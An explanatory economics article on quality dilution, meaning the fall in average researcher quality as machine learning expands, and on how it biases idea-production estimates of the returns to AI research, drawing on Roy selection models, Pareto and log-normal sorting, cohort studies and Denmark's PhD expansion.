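# Quality dilution as machine-learning research expands

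## Headcount, average quality and effective research input

Quality dilution is a fall in the average quality of a field's researchers caused by who joins as the field grows. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000, and the average researcher at the end gets half as much done as the average researcher at the start. If the difference lies in the people, with problems no harder and equipment no worse, the field has ten times as many researchers but only five times as much research going into it.

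Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, has grown so fast that something like this may have happened there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Estimates of how much effort AI progress takes often start from staff counts like these.

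Three quantities need separate names. Headcount, written L, is the number of people doing research in the field. Average quality is the research output per head that comes from the people themselves, for a given difficulty of problem and a given stock of equipment. Effective research input, written Z, is the product of the two:

Z = L × average quality

In the example, Z rises from 1,000 (1,000 × 1) to 5,000 (10,000 × 0.5). If the original 1,000 researchers stayed as good as they were, the 9,000 newcomers must average about 0.44. Under dilution, newcomers still add to the total, but less on average than a headcount implies.

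Whether average quality rises or falls depends on the marginal entrant, who joins only because the field has expanded. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, the economists Ekerdt and Wu (2024) state that average quality falls when the marginal entrant is worse than the current average, or in symbols when dZ/dL < Z/L. Growth can also raise average quality, if the marginal entrant is better than the current average.

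### What "quality" can mean

Average quality lumps together at least four things, and they behave differently once growth slows.

Fixed ability is the part of a person's ability that experience and teaching change little. If a field recruits the most able people first, its average ability falls as long as its share of the workforce grows. Ekerdt and Wu call this decline transitional because it ends when the share stops rising, but the average stays lower for as long as the field keeps its larger share. A field that grows only as fast as the workforce draws on the same range of ability every year, however large it gets.

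A shortage of experience eases as growth slows. In a field that doubles every two years, half the researchers have been there for less than two years. If careers last thirty years, the average time in the field is about 2.9 years, and it eventually rises to about ten if the doubling time lengthens to ten years. It is less clear that experience improves research. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of a scientist's work declines steadily over the career. The decline is easy to miss because abler authors keep publishing for longer. If machine learning resembles biomedicine in this respect, which is far from certain, a young field benefits from having many people in their most creative years, but it also has many weaker researchers who have not yet left.

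Training is what researchers gain from supervisors, courses and colleagues. Rapid growth can spread a fixed number of good supervisors over many more students. The effects of training are hard to separate from those of ability, because good programs choose good applicants. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* addresses this problem with data on applicants to MIT's economics PhD program, using the admissions committee's rankings to control for how promising each applicant looked. The controls substantially shrank the gap between graduates of elite schools and the rest, but large differences remained in what the schools contributed. People who receive less training when they enter the field may carry that deficit through much of their careers, so this kind of dilution fades more slowly than inexperience.

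Average quality also depends on fit, the match between a person's talents and the work. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives each worker a general ability that counts in any graduate job, plus separate abilities for research and for other skilled work, so someone with high general ability can still be a mediocre researcher. Growth could raise or lower average fit. High pay may attract people whose talents lie elsewhere, but some people who are very well suited to the field enter only once it is well known. Some bad matches are temporary because the people leave.

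These components are hard to separate in real data. In the appendix to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) group American inventors by the year of their first patent. After controlling for the year of each patent, they find that inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap could reflect declining ability, but it could also reflect inexperience. A regression cannot isolate the effects of entry year, patent year and experience, because experience equals the patent year minus the entry year, so fixing any two also fixes the third. Ekerdt and Wu count only each inventor's first ten years, which they regard as a partial remedy.

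### Other reasons output per head falls

Researchers can also produce less even if they are as good as before. This can happen in four main ways, and any of them can look like dilution in a data series that records only headcount and results.

The problems may get harder. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from about 100 to about 150, so the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Dilution from expansion cannot explain this decline, because the research effort did not expand. The cause is less clear for computer chips. According to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers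 as in the early 1970s. A rise that large could reflect both harder problems and weaker recruits.

Researchers may duplicate one another's work. If two equally good teams pursue the same idea and publish a week apart, the second team's work adds almost nothing. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Ekerdt and Wu point out that duplication depends on the number of researchers, whereas dilution depends on their share of the workforce, so duplication keeps getting worse in a field that grows while its share of the workforce stays constant. They also argue that earnings data can distinguish the two, because dilution changes the spread of researchers' pay and duplication does not.

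Newcomers may have more to learn before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. If reaching the frontier takes five years of study where it once took two, each researcher loses three productive years without being any less talented. Ekerdt and Wu accept that this could explain part of the decline in their patent data.

Finally, each researcher may have less computing power as a field grows. If a field has ten times the people but five times the chips, each researcher can run half as many experiments. The opposite has happened at the top of the AI industry. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses growth rates for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 equivalent to about 3.7-fold a year for computing power and 2.3-fold a year for staff. Computing power per employee therefore grew by more than half each year, which would tend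 to hide any dilution in staff quality.

### The idea production function

Economists relate research to progress with an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = A^φ · Z^λ

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it improves. In work on AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a system needs less computation to reach a given level of performance.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. With φ = 1, a constant research input keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. With φ = 0, the same input yields the same absolute improvement each year, as with corn. With φ below 0, it yields smaller absolute improvements over time because the easier discoveries have already been made. Models in which φ is below 1, so that steady growth needs ever more research input, are called semi-endogenous growth models.

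The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding simultaneous research effort raises output. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the number of discoveries per year. If λ is 0.5, doubling discoveries takes four times the input, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, A^(φ−1) · Z^λ. For that rate to hold steady, Z^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^(1−φ), which means that λ times the growth rate of Z equals (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

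r = λ/(1−φ) = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of Z

This ratio, r = λ/(1−φ), is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, r is 1.5, so doubling cumulative effort multiplies technology by about 2.8. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses β for 1−φ, so r there is λ/β.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains r with a toy example in which research consists of writing papers. If successive doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 papers, r is about 0.63, and if they take 2, 3 and 4.5, it is about 1.7. When r = 1, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before. If AI systems did the research themselves, doubling their efficiency would double the number that the same hardware could run, so with r above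 1, each doubling would arrive sooner than the last.

A wrong input series can move an estimate across it. Suppose that technology in the opening example also improved tenfold, at a steady percentage rate, and that λ is 1. Someone who counts heads compares a tenfold improvement with a tenfold input and gets r = 1 and φ = 0. The true input grew only fivefold, so the right answer is r = ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.43, and φ is about 0.30. For λ = 1 and steady growth the error has a simple form:

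φ from headcount = true φ + (change in log average quality) ÷ (change in log A)

In the example, the second term is −0.69/2.30, or −0.30. Ignoring dilution makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that the more than sixfold growth in the number of American researchers between 1960 and 2017 implies φ = −0.8 if their average quality never changed. Any decline in quality over that period would make this estimate too negative.

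Measuring research input by spending instead of headcount does not obviously help. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by a wage to get what they call the effective number of researchers, but this is not the same as Z. Ekerdt and Wu show the problem with using researchers' average wage. Suppose employers pay $100,000 per unit of quality and the field has 10,000 people of quality 0.5. The wage bill is $500 million and the average wage is $50,000. Dividing the wage bill by the average wage gives 10,000, which is the headcount, but the effective input is 5,000. The right divisor is the price of a unit of quality, which cannot be calculated from average pay without knowing average quality.

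Other errors in the input series bias r in different directions. Erdil and colleagues warn that researcher counts leave out growth in computing power for experiments. If computing grew faster than staff, true input grew faster than the count suggests and the estimate of r is too high, the opposite of the error from dilution. Cunningham and colleagues address this by averaging the growth rates of people and computing, weighted by spending on each. They also ask AI companies for staff figures split by seniority and role, so that staff need not be treated as a single group. Ho and Whitfill suspect that adding universities to the company figures would raise r, because academic research has probably expanded more slowly and including it would lower measured input growth. Forethought reports an estimate of r = 1.4 for computer vision, based on researcher numbers, and lists a change in average researcher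 quality as one reason it could be wrong.

### When a few people do most of the work

All of this assumes that average quality is a reliable measure, and it may not be. Contributions to research tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for a large share of the total. Progress can be similarly uneven. Erdil and colleagues chart the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024, and find years of small gains with one conspicuous jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

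Suppose that ten people in the original field of 1,000 produce half of its output, 50 units each, while the other 990 produce about half a unit each. If 9,000 newcomers join, each as good as those 990, average quality falls from 1 to about 0.55, even though nobody has got worse and the typical newcomer is as good as the typical incumbent. If ten of the 9,000 are instead as productive as the original ten, total output is about 9% higher. A survey of a few hundred newcomers would probably miss all ten.

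## What selection models predict when a field grows

The people who join a field as it grows had some reason for staying out before. They may have been worse at the work than those already doing it, or had better-paid work elsewhere. These reasons can have opposite effects on average quality. Economists analyse such choices with the Roy model, which goes back to a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy about people choosing between hunting and fishing. Everyone has some skill at both but can practise only one, and picks whichever pays them more.

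Hotz (2011), in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, writes that Roy corrected economists' mistaken assumption that a fisherman who switched to hunting would gain the difference between the two groups' average earnings. Hunters had reason to choose hunting, and a fisherman who took it up might catch very little.

### When the marginal entrant is below average

If Z is a field's total quality and L is the number of people in it, adding people changes average quality, Z/L, at the rate (dZ/dL − Z/L)/L. The average therefore falls only if the marginal entrant is below the current average. The Roy model helps show when that happens.

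Put research in place of hunting and all other work in place of fishing. A person's log pay is μ_R + ε_R in research and μ_O + ε_O elsewhere. Each μ is the going rate for the work, and each ε is how far the person's ability at it lies above or below the population average, in logs. The person enters research if

ε_R − ε_O > μ_O − μ_R

Entry therefore depends on comparative advantage, which means being better at research than at other work, after allowing for what each pays. Autor (2026) points out in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* that even the person with the most ability in one occupation will choose the other if their skills earn more there.

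Suppose that ε_R and ε_O follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_R and σ_O and correlation ρ. From Autor's derivation, the average ε_R is:

- among all researchers: c × M(z)
- among marginal entrants: c × z

Here z is the bar for entry, measured in standard deviations of ε_R − ε_O, and M(z) is the average of a standard normal variable above z. The constant c is (σ_R² − ρσ_Rσ_O) divided by the standard deviation of ε_R − ε_O. The average of everything above a bar is higher than the bar, so M(z) is always greater than z. If c is positive, marginal entrants are worse than the average researcher and growth causes dilution. If c is negative, they are better and growth raises average quality. So dilution occurs when

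ρ < σ_R/σ_O

When both kinds of work have the same spread, selection models always predict dilution unless the correlation between them is perfect. They don't predict it when the same people are good at both and the other work rewards talent much more steeply.

For example, let σ_R be 0.5 and σ_O be 1, and let research grow from 1% to 10% of the population because its pay rises. This tenfold growth in headcount multiplies effective research input by about 8.8 if the correlation is 0.2 and by about 12.3 if it is 0.8. At the higher correlation, many of the people best at research are even more valuable elsewhere, so they stay out until research pays enough.

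Something like this seems to have happened in finance. *Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth* (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2012) cites evidence that highly skilled people avoided the industry while heavy regulation kept its pay low, and entered after deregulation raised it. If able people stayed in physics or finance while machine learning paid academic salaries, the boom in AI pay could have raised the field's average ability.

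Selection cannot be negative in both occupations at once, because, as Autor shows, that would require a correlation above 1. When research is negatively selected and its pay rises, average ability rises in both occupations, because the people who move into research are less able than the colleagues they leave but more able than the ones they join.

A field can also draw new researchers from more than one group. In Ekerdt and Wu's version of the model, which they estimate for American researchers, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. New researchers can therefore be graduates who would otherwise have taken another skilled job, or people who would otherwise not have gone to college. These two groups can differ from the average researcher in opposite directions, so hiring a physicist into a machine-learning group need not have the same effect on quality as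 hiring from a newly opened degree course.

These results depend partly on the assumption that skills are normally distributed. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, found that most of the model's main implications hold if differences in skill follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the normal but excludes many heavy-tailed distributions. Few hold for distributions in general. Heckman and Sedlacek (1990), in *Self-selection and the Distribution of Hourly Wages*, rejected the simplest version of the model because it fit wages badly, and had much more success with a version in which people could also choose not to work for pay. These findings are a reason to use the model to predict the direction of an effect, and to be more careful about its size.

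### Strict sorting with heavy-tailed ability

The size of the effect depends on how widely ability varies and how closely the order of entry follows it. An extreme case is strict sorting, in which people join in order of research ability, best first. The Roy model gives this result if everyone would earn the same outside research.

Suppose also that ability follows a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for heavy-tailed quantities such as top incomes. The share of people with ability above a is then (a_min/a)^α, where a_min is the lowest ability in the pool and α is the tail exponent. A lower α means a heavier tail.

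If the field recruits a share s of the pool, the least able recruit has ability a_min · s^(−1/α). The average of a Pareto variable above any threshold is α/(α−1) times the threshold, so

average quality = α/(α−1) · a_min · s^(−1/α)

Total effective research input is the average per recruit times the number of recruits, so it is proportional to s^(1−1/α) when the pool is fixed. If the field grows tenfold, the total rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, at α = 2, and by about 4.6 at α = 3. At α = 2, if the first 1,000 people average one unit each, the next 9,000 average about 0.24.

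The marginal entrant is (α−1)/α times as good as the average, which is half as good at α = 2 and two thirds as good at α = 3. Because this fraction does not depend on the field's size, each tenfold increase in the share entering the field lowers the average by the same proportion.

Headcounts and results alone cannot distinguish dilution from duplication of effort. With a fixed pool, Z is proportional to L^(1−1/α), so under strict sorting at α = 2, Z grows with L exactly as it would with duplication of effort at λ = 0.5 and no dilution.

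One way to estimate α is from the number of papers scientists publish. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* collects studies of these counts, most of which fit power laws with exponents from about 1 to more than 3. If those exponents describe the number of authors with a given number of papers, as in the paper's economics example, then α is one lower, from about 0 to somewhat above 2. When α is 1 or less, the formula no longer works because the Pareto distribution has no finite average. In a real pool of finite size, a handful of people would then produce most of the output however many others joined. But paper counts also reflect luck, seniority, equipment and co-authors, so ability probably varies less than publication counts do.

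### Imperfect sorting

A field cannot recruit strictly on research ability, because no one can observe that ability before people do research. People enter based on some combination of grades, interest, money and having met the right supervisor. We can call this combination the entry signal and assume that the field takes the people with the highest signal.

The log-normal distribution makes this case easy to work out. If the logarithm of ability is normal with a standard deviation of 1, someone at the threshold of the top 1% is about ten times as productive as the median person, and someone at the threshold of the top 0.1% is about 22 times as productive. If the entry signal is also normal and has correlation k with log ability, the average quality of recruits relative to the whole pool is Φ(k − z)/s, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cutoff that leaves a share s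 above it.

| Correlation of entry signal with log ability | Average quality at 0.1% of the pool | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict sorting) | 18.3 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If ability is log-normal, a field that grows from 0.1% to 1% of the pool has ten times the people but only about 5 times the effective input under strict sorting, or about 7 times with a correlation of 0.5. Growing from 1% to 10% multiplies effective input by a further 4.2 under strict sorting, or 6.4 with the weaker correlation. Dilution therefore becomes more severe as the field takes a larger share, unlike with Pareto ability.

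The Roy model produces a correlation of 0.5 if talents for research and for other work are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. People only need to have good alternatives to research; they don't have to misjudge their own ability.

Weak sorting reduces dilution because the field's average quality is lower to begin with. At 1% of the pool, the field with the weaker signal still has little more than a third of the effective input of a strictly sorted field of the same size. If average quality holds up well during an expansion, recruitment may have been excellent, but it could equally have been nearly random from the start.

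The spread of ability creates a similar ambiguity. If the standard deviation of log ability is σ instead of 1, the formula becomes Φ(kσ − z)/s, so only the product of k and σ matters. Perfect sorting with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the same figures as a correlation of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. We therefore can't tell from a measured fall in average quality whether people differ little in ability or the field is bad at selecting for it.

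Imperfect sorting also leaves exceptional people outside the field. In a pool of a million with k = 0.5, a field of 1,000 includes about 54 of the thousand most able people, and a field of 10,000 includes about 230. The average falls by 29% over this expansion, but the number of people from the top thousandth more than quadruples. Under strict sorting that number could not rise, because the original 1,000 would already be the thousand most able. If a few exceptional researchers account for most progress, this increase matters more than the fall in the average.

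### When the pool grows too

The calculations so far held the pool fixed. If the pool grows in proportion to the field, and its new members have the same range of ability as the old ones, tenfold growth in headcount gives ten times the effective input, whatever α is.

Cases in between are easy to work out for Pareto ability with strict sorting. Writing N for the size of the pool, effective input is proportional to

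N^(1/α) · L^(1−1/α)

At α = 2, a field that grows tenfold while its pool doubles gets about 4.5 times the input, compared with 3.2 times if the pool had not grown. If the pool doubles and the field stays the same size, average quality rises by 41% because selection can be stricter.

It is hard to say what the pool is. It might be the whole workforce, everyone with a degree in a quantitative subject, or everyone who has heard of the field and could get a job in it. In a young field, this last group can grow much faster than the population. Removing a barrier to entry also enlarges the pool, and Ekerdt and Wu cite work by Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow on how falling discrimination raises productivity. Someone who could not enter before may be much better than the incumbents, however fast the field is growing.

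But the pool can also grow without adding anyone good enough to recruit. Under strict sorting, this happens if universities start awarding the relevant degree to weaker students. The factor N^(1/α) assumes that the added people are as likely to be very able as those already in the pool. So a rising number of graduates does not by itself show that the average quality of recruits won't fall.

### How growth makes a field less experienced

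Even if newcomers are as able as incumbents, they are newer. Suppose that headcount grows at a steady continuous rate g and nobody leaves. Everyone with at least T years in the field was there T years ago, when headcount was e^(−gT) times what it is now. The share with less than T years is therefore

1 − e^(−gT)

At g = 0.30 (about 35% growth a year), 59% of researchers have been in the field for less than three years, compared with 14% at g = 0.05.

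The biomedical evidence leaves it in doubt whether inexperience lowers output. If it does, and people in their first three years get half as much done as everyone else, average quality is about 0.93 in the field growing at 5% and 0.70 in the one growing at 30%, relative to a field with no beginners. Speeding up growth from 5% to 30% would therefore cut the average by about a quarter.

This cut happens only once. If the field keeps growing at 30% a year, the mix of experience stays the same, so headcount and effective input grow at the same rate. Experience dilution distorts the measured growth rate of research input only while the field's growth is speeding up or slowing down. When growth slows, average experience rises and effective input grows faster than headcount.

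If nobody leaves, the share of people who joined less than T years ago is one minus the ratio of headcount T years ago to headcount now, even if growth is uneven. If an AI company's staff doubles each year for two years, three quarters of its people have been there for less than two years. If it triples each year, the share is eight ninths. These figures overstate the staff's inexperience in research, because many of them did research elsewhere first.

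If a field grows at rate g and people leave at a rate δ regardless of how long they have been in it, the share with under T years becomes 1 − e^(−(g+δ)T). With δ = 0.10, the three-year figures rise from 59% to 70% in the fast-growing field and from 14% to 36% in the slow one. Turnover narrows the gap between the fields from 45 to 34 percentage points, so a comparison that ignores it overstates how much fast growth dilutes quality. If beginners leave more often than others, as seems likely in a field where many people try research and give up, the formula will be wrong by an amount that depends on who leaves.

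### Evidence from expanding sectors

Economists have tested whether whole sectors of the economy lose average ability as they expand. This bears on the old puzzle of why measured productivity grows more slowly in services than in manufacturing. The usual explanation is Baumol's cost disease. A barber today cuts hair about as fast as a barber a century ago, so an economy's overall growth slows as it shifts toward such work.

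In *Structural transformation, the mismeasurement of productivity growth, and the cost disease*, Young (2014) proposed that selection could produce the same pattern. As services expanded, they drew in workers less suited to them, while manufacturing shrank and kept its best workers. Marginal Revolution's *Is the cost disease of services an illusion?* (2014) explains why this requires skills in the two sectors to be only loosely correlated. A typist is then likely to type better than a lawyer would, so comparative and absolute advantage coincide, and each sector's marginal worker is one of its weaker ones.

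Testing this takes some care, because a sector may expand for reasons connected with its productivity. Young used changes in military spending, which move workers between industries for reasons that should have little to do with how productive those industries are becoming. The elasticity of average worker ability with respect to a sector's share of employment came out substantially negative, though imprecise. (For comparison, strict sorting with Pareto ability implies an elasticity of −1/α, so −0.5 would correspond to α = 2.)

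The correction was large enough to remove the puzzle. In the working-paper version of Young (2013), conventional estimates show productivity growing 0.8 percentage points a year faster in goods than in services in the United States, and 1.4 points faster in the OECD countries. The corrected estimates range from a 0.5-point advantage for goods to a 0.4-point advantage for services. That range is too wide to establish that productivity grows equally fast in both sectors, and Young claims only that it is plausible.

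Later work weakens the case. Shu's *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services* compares the pay of American workers who left manufacturing with that of people already in the sectors they joined. The movers earned less than the incumbents in education, health and public services, as Young's account would suggest, but more in professional services.

The standard selection model doesn't allow new workers to be more skilled than existing ones, so Shu (2021) built one that does. In the published version, the estimated effect of selection on labour productivity growth in professional services is 10 percentage points higher than in a conventional model. Shu concludes that selection contributes little to the cost disease across services as a whole.

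Pay is an imperfect measure of ability, and people who leave manufacturing are an unusual sample of those who might take up research. Still, Shu looked at entrants directly, whereas Young inferred their quality from changes in a sector's productivity. Shu found that entrants were worse in some parts of one country's service sector and better in others. A model that assumes marginal entrants are worse would have missed the cases where they were better, and nothing guarantees that machine learning resembles the sectors where they were worse.

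### Why losing marginal people can cost little

If newcomers at the margin add little, a field should be able to lose them without much harm. Jaimovich and Rebelo (2017), in *Nonlinear Effects of Taxation on Growth*, use this idea to explain why moderate differences in tax rates seem to have little effect on countries' long-run growth, while very strong disincentives greatly damage it.

In one model, each person chooses between a job that pays everyone the same wage and innovation, which pays in proportion to ability. Ability follows a Pareto distribution. A tax on profits makes innovation less attractive, and the first people to leave are those who earned only slightly more as innovators than they would as workers. The best innovators stay until the tax is very high.

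The working-paper version gives a numerical example with a tail exponent of 1.5, chosen to match the top of the American income distribution. At that exponent, the marginal innovator is a third as productive as the average one, and raising the tax from 30% to 60% lowers growth from 2% to 1.65% a year. In an otherwise similar economy where everyone is equally able, the same increase lowers growth from 2% to 1%. In the unequal economy, growth falls faster at higher tax rates, and raising the tax from 60% to 79% lowers growth by as much as raising it from 30% to 60%.

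Their growth equation follows the same rule, s^(1−1/α). With an exponent of 1.5, growth varies with the cube root of the share of people who innovate, so the fall in growth from 2% to 1.65%, a drop of less than a fifth, means that about 44% of innovators have left. Doubling the number of innovators would raise growth by only 26%.

The result depends on strict sorting, which comes from giving everyone the same wage outside innovation. If outside wages varied, a top innovator who could also have been a highly paid surgeon might be among the first to leave, and the field would lose some of its best people even at moderate tax rates. Contractions would then reduce innovation more than in Jaimovich and Rebelo's example, and expansions would increase it more.

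The exponent is also open to doubt because incomes at the top reflect luck and market power as well as ability. Jaimovich and Rebelo support a skewed distribution by citing a study in which almost half of patents received no more than one citation, while fewer than one in a thousand received more than 100. But a patent's success depends partly on chance, so talent could be distributed much more evenly than results. If success is mostly luck, the marginal entrant has nearly the same chance as anyone else of producing a highly cited patent.

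### If ability can change and researchers work together

All these selection models hold each person's ability fixed. Heckman (2022) states this assumption in lecture slides on the Roy model, where people do not invest in changing their skills. The simplification is reasonable over a year or two but poor over twenty, because when a field starts to pay well, students choose different degrees, practise earlier and work harder to get in.

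Relaxing the assumption could reverse a mild dilution but probably not a severe one. In the log-normal case with a correlation of 0.5, tenfold growth cuts the average by 29%, and everyone's skills would have to improve by 41% to make up for it. Better textbooks, courses and software might bring that about over a decade. In the Pareto case with α = 2, offsetting the same growth would require everyone to become about 3.2 times as good, which is hard to believe.

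The models also add up individual contributions as if each person worked alone, so Z rises by exactly what the newcomers produce. In practice, a newcomer can change how much other people get done, for example by running a leading researcher's experiments or by needing supervision that takes up the researcher's time.

In the Pareto example, 1,000 incumbents produce 1,000 units and 9,000 newcomers add about 2,160. If the newcomers' help makes each incumbent 20% more productive, the total rises by another 200 units. If it doubles the incumbents' output, the total is about 4,160, so tenfold growth in the field yields 4.2 times the original output instead of 3.2. Supervising newcomers could reduce output by just as much. If it took half the incumbents' time, the total would be about 2,660. These effects matter most when ability is heavy-tailed, because the incumbents then account for so much of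 the output.

Economists have built Roy models in which people affect one another. Autor describes one by Chandra and Staiger about heart attacks, which hospitals can treat with surgery or drugs. Within any one region, patients on the margin between the two treatments gain less from surgery than the patients best suited to it, which is the same pattern as dilution. But hospitals in regions that operate more often also become better at operating, so every surgical patient there benefits, including those on the margin. In Chandra and Staiger's equations, the benefit of each treatment rises with the share of patients who receive it.

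If the model is applied to researchers instead of patients, the benefit of doing research rises with the share of people who do it, because they share code, datasets and know-how. A field could then recruit less able people every year and still get more out of each of them. Some of the gain would come from better tools and some from better training, and output per person would not show how much came from each.

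## Evidence from earlier expansions of science and training

Selection models cannot settle whether newcomers to a growing field are worse than the people already in it, because the answer depends on how talent and pay vary across jobs. Earlier expansions give some evidence. Some researchers have compared scientists who started at different times. Others have studied sudden changes in how many people entered a field or wanted to enter it, because the effects of sudden changes are easier to isolate.

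### Comparing cohorts of scientists

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made an early version of the dilution argument in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He argued that the number of eminent scientists grows more slowly than the total number of scientists. Under a rule of thumb often named after Price, the number of leading scientists grows with the square root of the total, so a field that grows a hundredfold has only ten times as many leading scientists.

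Price also looked at how many papers scientists write. For every 100 who publish one article in their careers, 25 publish two, about 11 publish three and about six publish four, according to *A foundational text in scientometrics* (2023), a review of the book. Each figure is 100 divided by the square of the number of articles, so 100/2² is 25 and 100/3² is about 11.

If this pattern holds in both large and small fields, roughly the same share of scientists in each has at least ten articles. The number of productive scientists then grows about as fast as the number of other scientists, so the pattern doesn't support Price's claim.

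The result is different if eminence is relative, for example if the eminent scientists are the smallest group that wrote half of all articles. If the inverse-square pattern holds up to the number of articles at which it predicts a single author, this group grows with roughly the three-quarter power of the number of scientists. A field with ten times as many scientists then has only about 5.6 times as many eminent ones, even though nobody has become less able. The larger field has a few extraordinarily prolific authors, so a smaller share of its members accounts for half the articles. Prizes are an even worse measure, because the number of Nobel Prizes hardly changes as the number of scientists grows.

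A test of Price's claim, such as Cole and Meyer's (1985) study of physicists, *Little science, big science revisited*, therefore needs a standard that does not depend on the field's size. Citation counts don't quite meet this requirement, because more papers come out after a given paper in a growing field than in a stable one, so a paper of unchanged quality collects more citations. If growth speeds up, the extra citations can hide a decline in quality.

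Levin and Stephan (1991) used several rounds of the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which covers people with American PhDs, to track the same scientists' publications over time. In five of the six subfields of physics and earth sciences they studied, a scientist's output rose with age and then fell. They also compared vintages, meaning groups of scientists who trained at different times, and did not generally find that the most recently trained were the most productive. Weaker recruits could have cancelled out an improvement in training, but it is equally possible that neither changed much. A vintage effect combines ability, training and how out of date a person's skills are, and publication counts don't measure the quality of the work.

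Following the same people over time matters because weaker scientists tend to leave research sooner. Yu and colleagues illustrate this in *Publish or Perish* with a model in which only high-ability scientists stay for the second of two career periods. Suppose half of every cohort produces 1 unit of research per period and the other half produces 0.4. Scientists in their first period average 0.7, and those in their second average 1. In a snapshot of active scientists in any year, the newest cohort therefore looks 30% less productive than the one before it, even though the two were identical when they started.

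Fast growth also lowers average quality for a time, because fewer of the weak scientists have had time to drop out. In this example, a field with 100 entrants per period has 100 young scientists and 50 old ones, and the average quality of all 150 is 0.8. If the number of entrants doubles each period, a field with 100 young scientists has only 25 old ones, and the average is 0.76. The entrants are as good as before, and the average recovers when growth stops.

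The distortion was large in the biomedical data, which cover 1980 to 2009. When Yu and colleagues compared all authors with one another, citations per article rose with experience and then fell. The steady decline mentioned earlier appeared only when they compared each author's articles across that author's own career. In that comparison, articles received 19 more citations when the first author was at the start of a career than at the end, a gap equal to 65% of the average. For last authors, who usually run the laboratory, the gap was 14 citations, or 48%. Scientists' output of articles peaked much later, after 21 to 25 years.

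This shows that comparing cohorts requires including people who left and observing each cohort at the same career stage. It does not show whether later cohorts are worse, because comparing authors only with themselves removes every fixed difference between people, including any difference between cohorts.

In machine learning, the bias could even be in the opposite direction. Many people write a few papers as students and then join companies, some of which publish little of their research. If companies hire the best students, the authors who keep publishing could be weaker than those who stop. Yu and colleagues also hesitate to extend their results to other fields because they presume creativity peaks earlier in more mathematical ones.

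### Doubling PhD places in Denmark

Studying a sudden expansion avoids some of these problems, because people who enter just before and just after it face similar conditions. In Denmark, about 1,200 people a year started PhDs until 2002, when the government began requiring universities to take more. By 2012 the number was about 2,400.

Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, matched Danish PhD students to their results on a cognitive test that the military gives to young men, usually at 18. Before the expansion, the average PhD student scored at the 83rd percentile. After it began, the average fell by about 0.6 percentile points a year, or about 6 points over ten years. On a conventional IQ scale, the 83rd percentile is about 114 and the 77th is about 111.

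This is the most direct measurement of fixed ability in any of these expansions, because the men took the test before they had any research training. Ekerdt and Wu cite it as evidence that research attracts the most able people first. The sorting is imperfect, however. About 0.5% of men at the median score ever started a PhD, compared with 6% to 7% in the top percentile. Even among men who scored in the top 1% and had fathers in the richest 5%, about 90% never started one.

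A 6-point fall is hard to interpret without knowing how research output varies with the score. Akcigit and colleagues model talent as a Pareto distribution and assume that universities admit everyone above a threshold who wants to do a PhD and can afford it. They choose a tail exponent of 2.2 to fit the data, including the spread of PhD graduates' incomes. An average at the 83rd percentile puts the threshold at the 66th, so 34% of people are above it. An average at the 77th percentile means that 46% are. Average talent is proportional to this share raised to the power −1/2.2, so it falls by about 13%. Twice as many students therefore bring about 1.7 times as much total talent into each year's intake.

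If Denmark had only added places, the model implies a much larger fall. With the same fraction of qualified people willing and able to enroll, doubling the intake would have required lowering the bar until 68% of people were above it. The average student would then have been at the 66th percentile, average talent would have fallen by 27%, and the intake's total talent would have risen by less than half. But the government also subsidized companies' research and PhD students' costs, which attracted able people who would otherwise have stayed out, so the pool grew along with the field.

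Akcigit and colleagues simulate these policies separately, spending the same amount on each:

| Policy | Increase in innovation | Average percentile of PhD students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 83 |
| More PhD places | 3.8% | 78 |
| Subsidy to companies' research | 6.4% | 84 |
| Subsidy to students' costs | 9.6% | 87 |

The number of researchers grows only under the first of the three policies. The research subsidy raises average ability because it makes research pay better while the number of places stays the same.

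The predictions about output roughly match what happened. PhD graduates from the larger cohorts produced more patents in total, but fewer per person. Unlike the test scores, patent counts don't measure ability alone. Students in the larger cohorts may also have had less time with their supervisors or more trouble finding jobs that involve inventing things.

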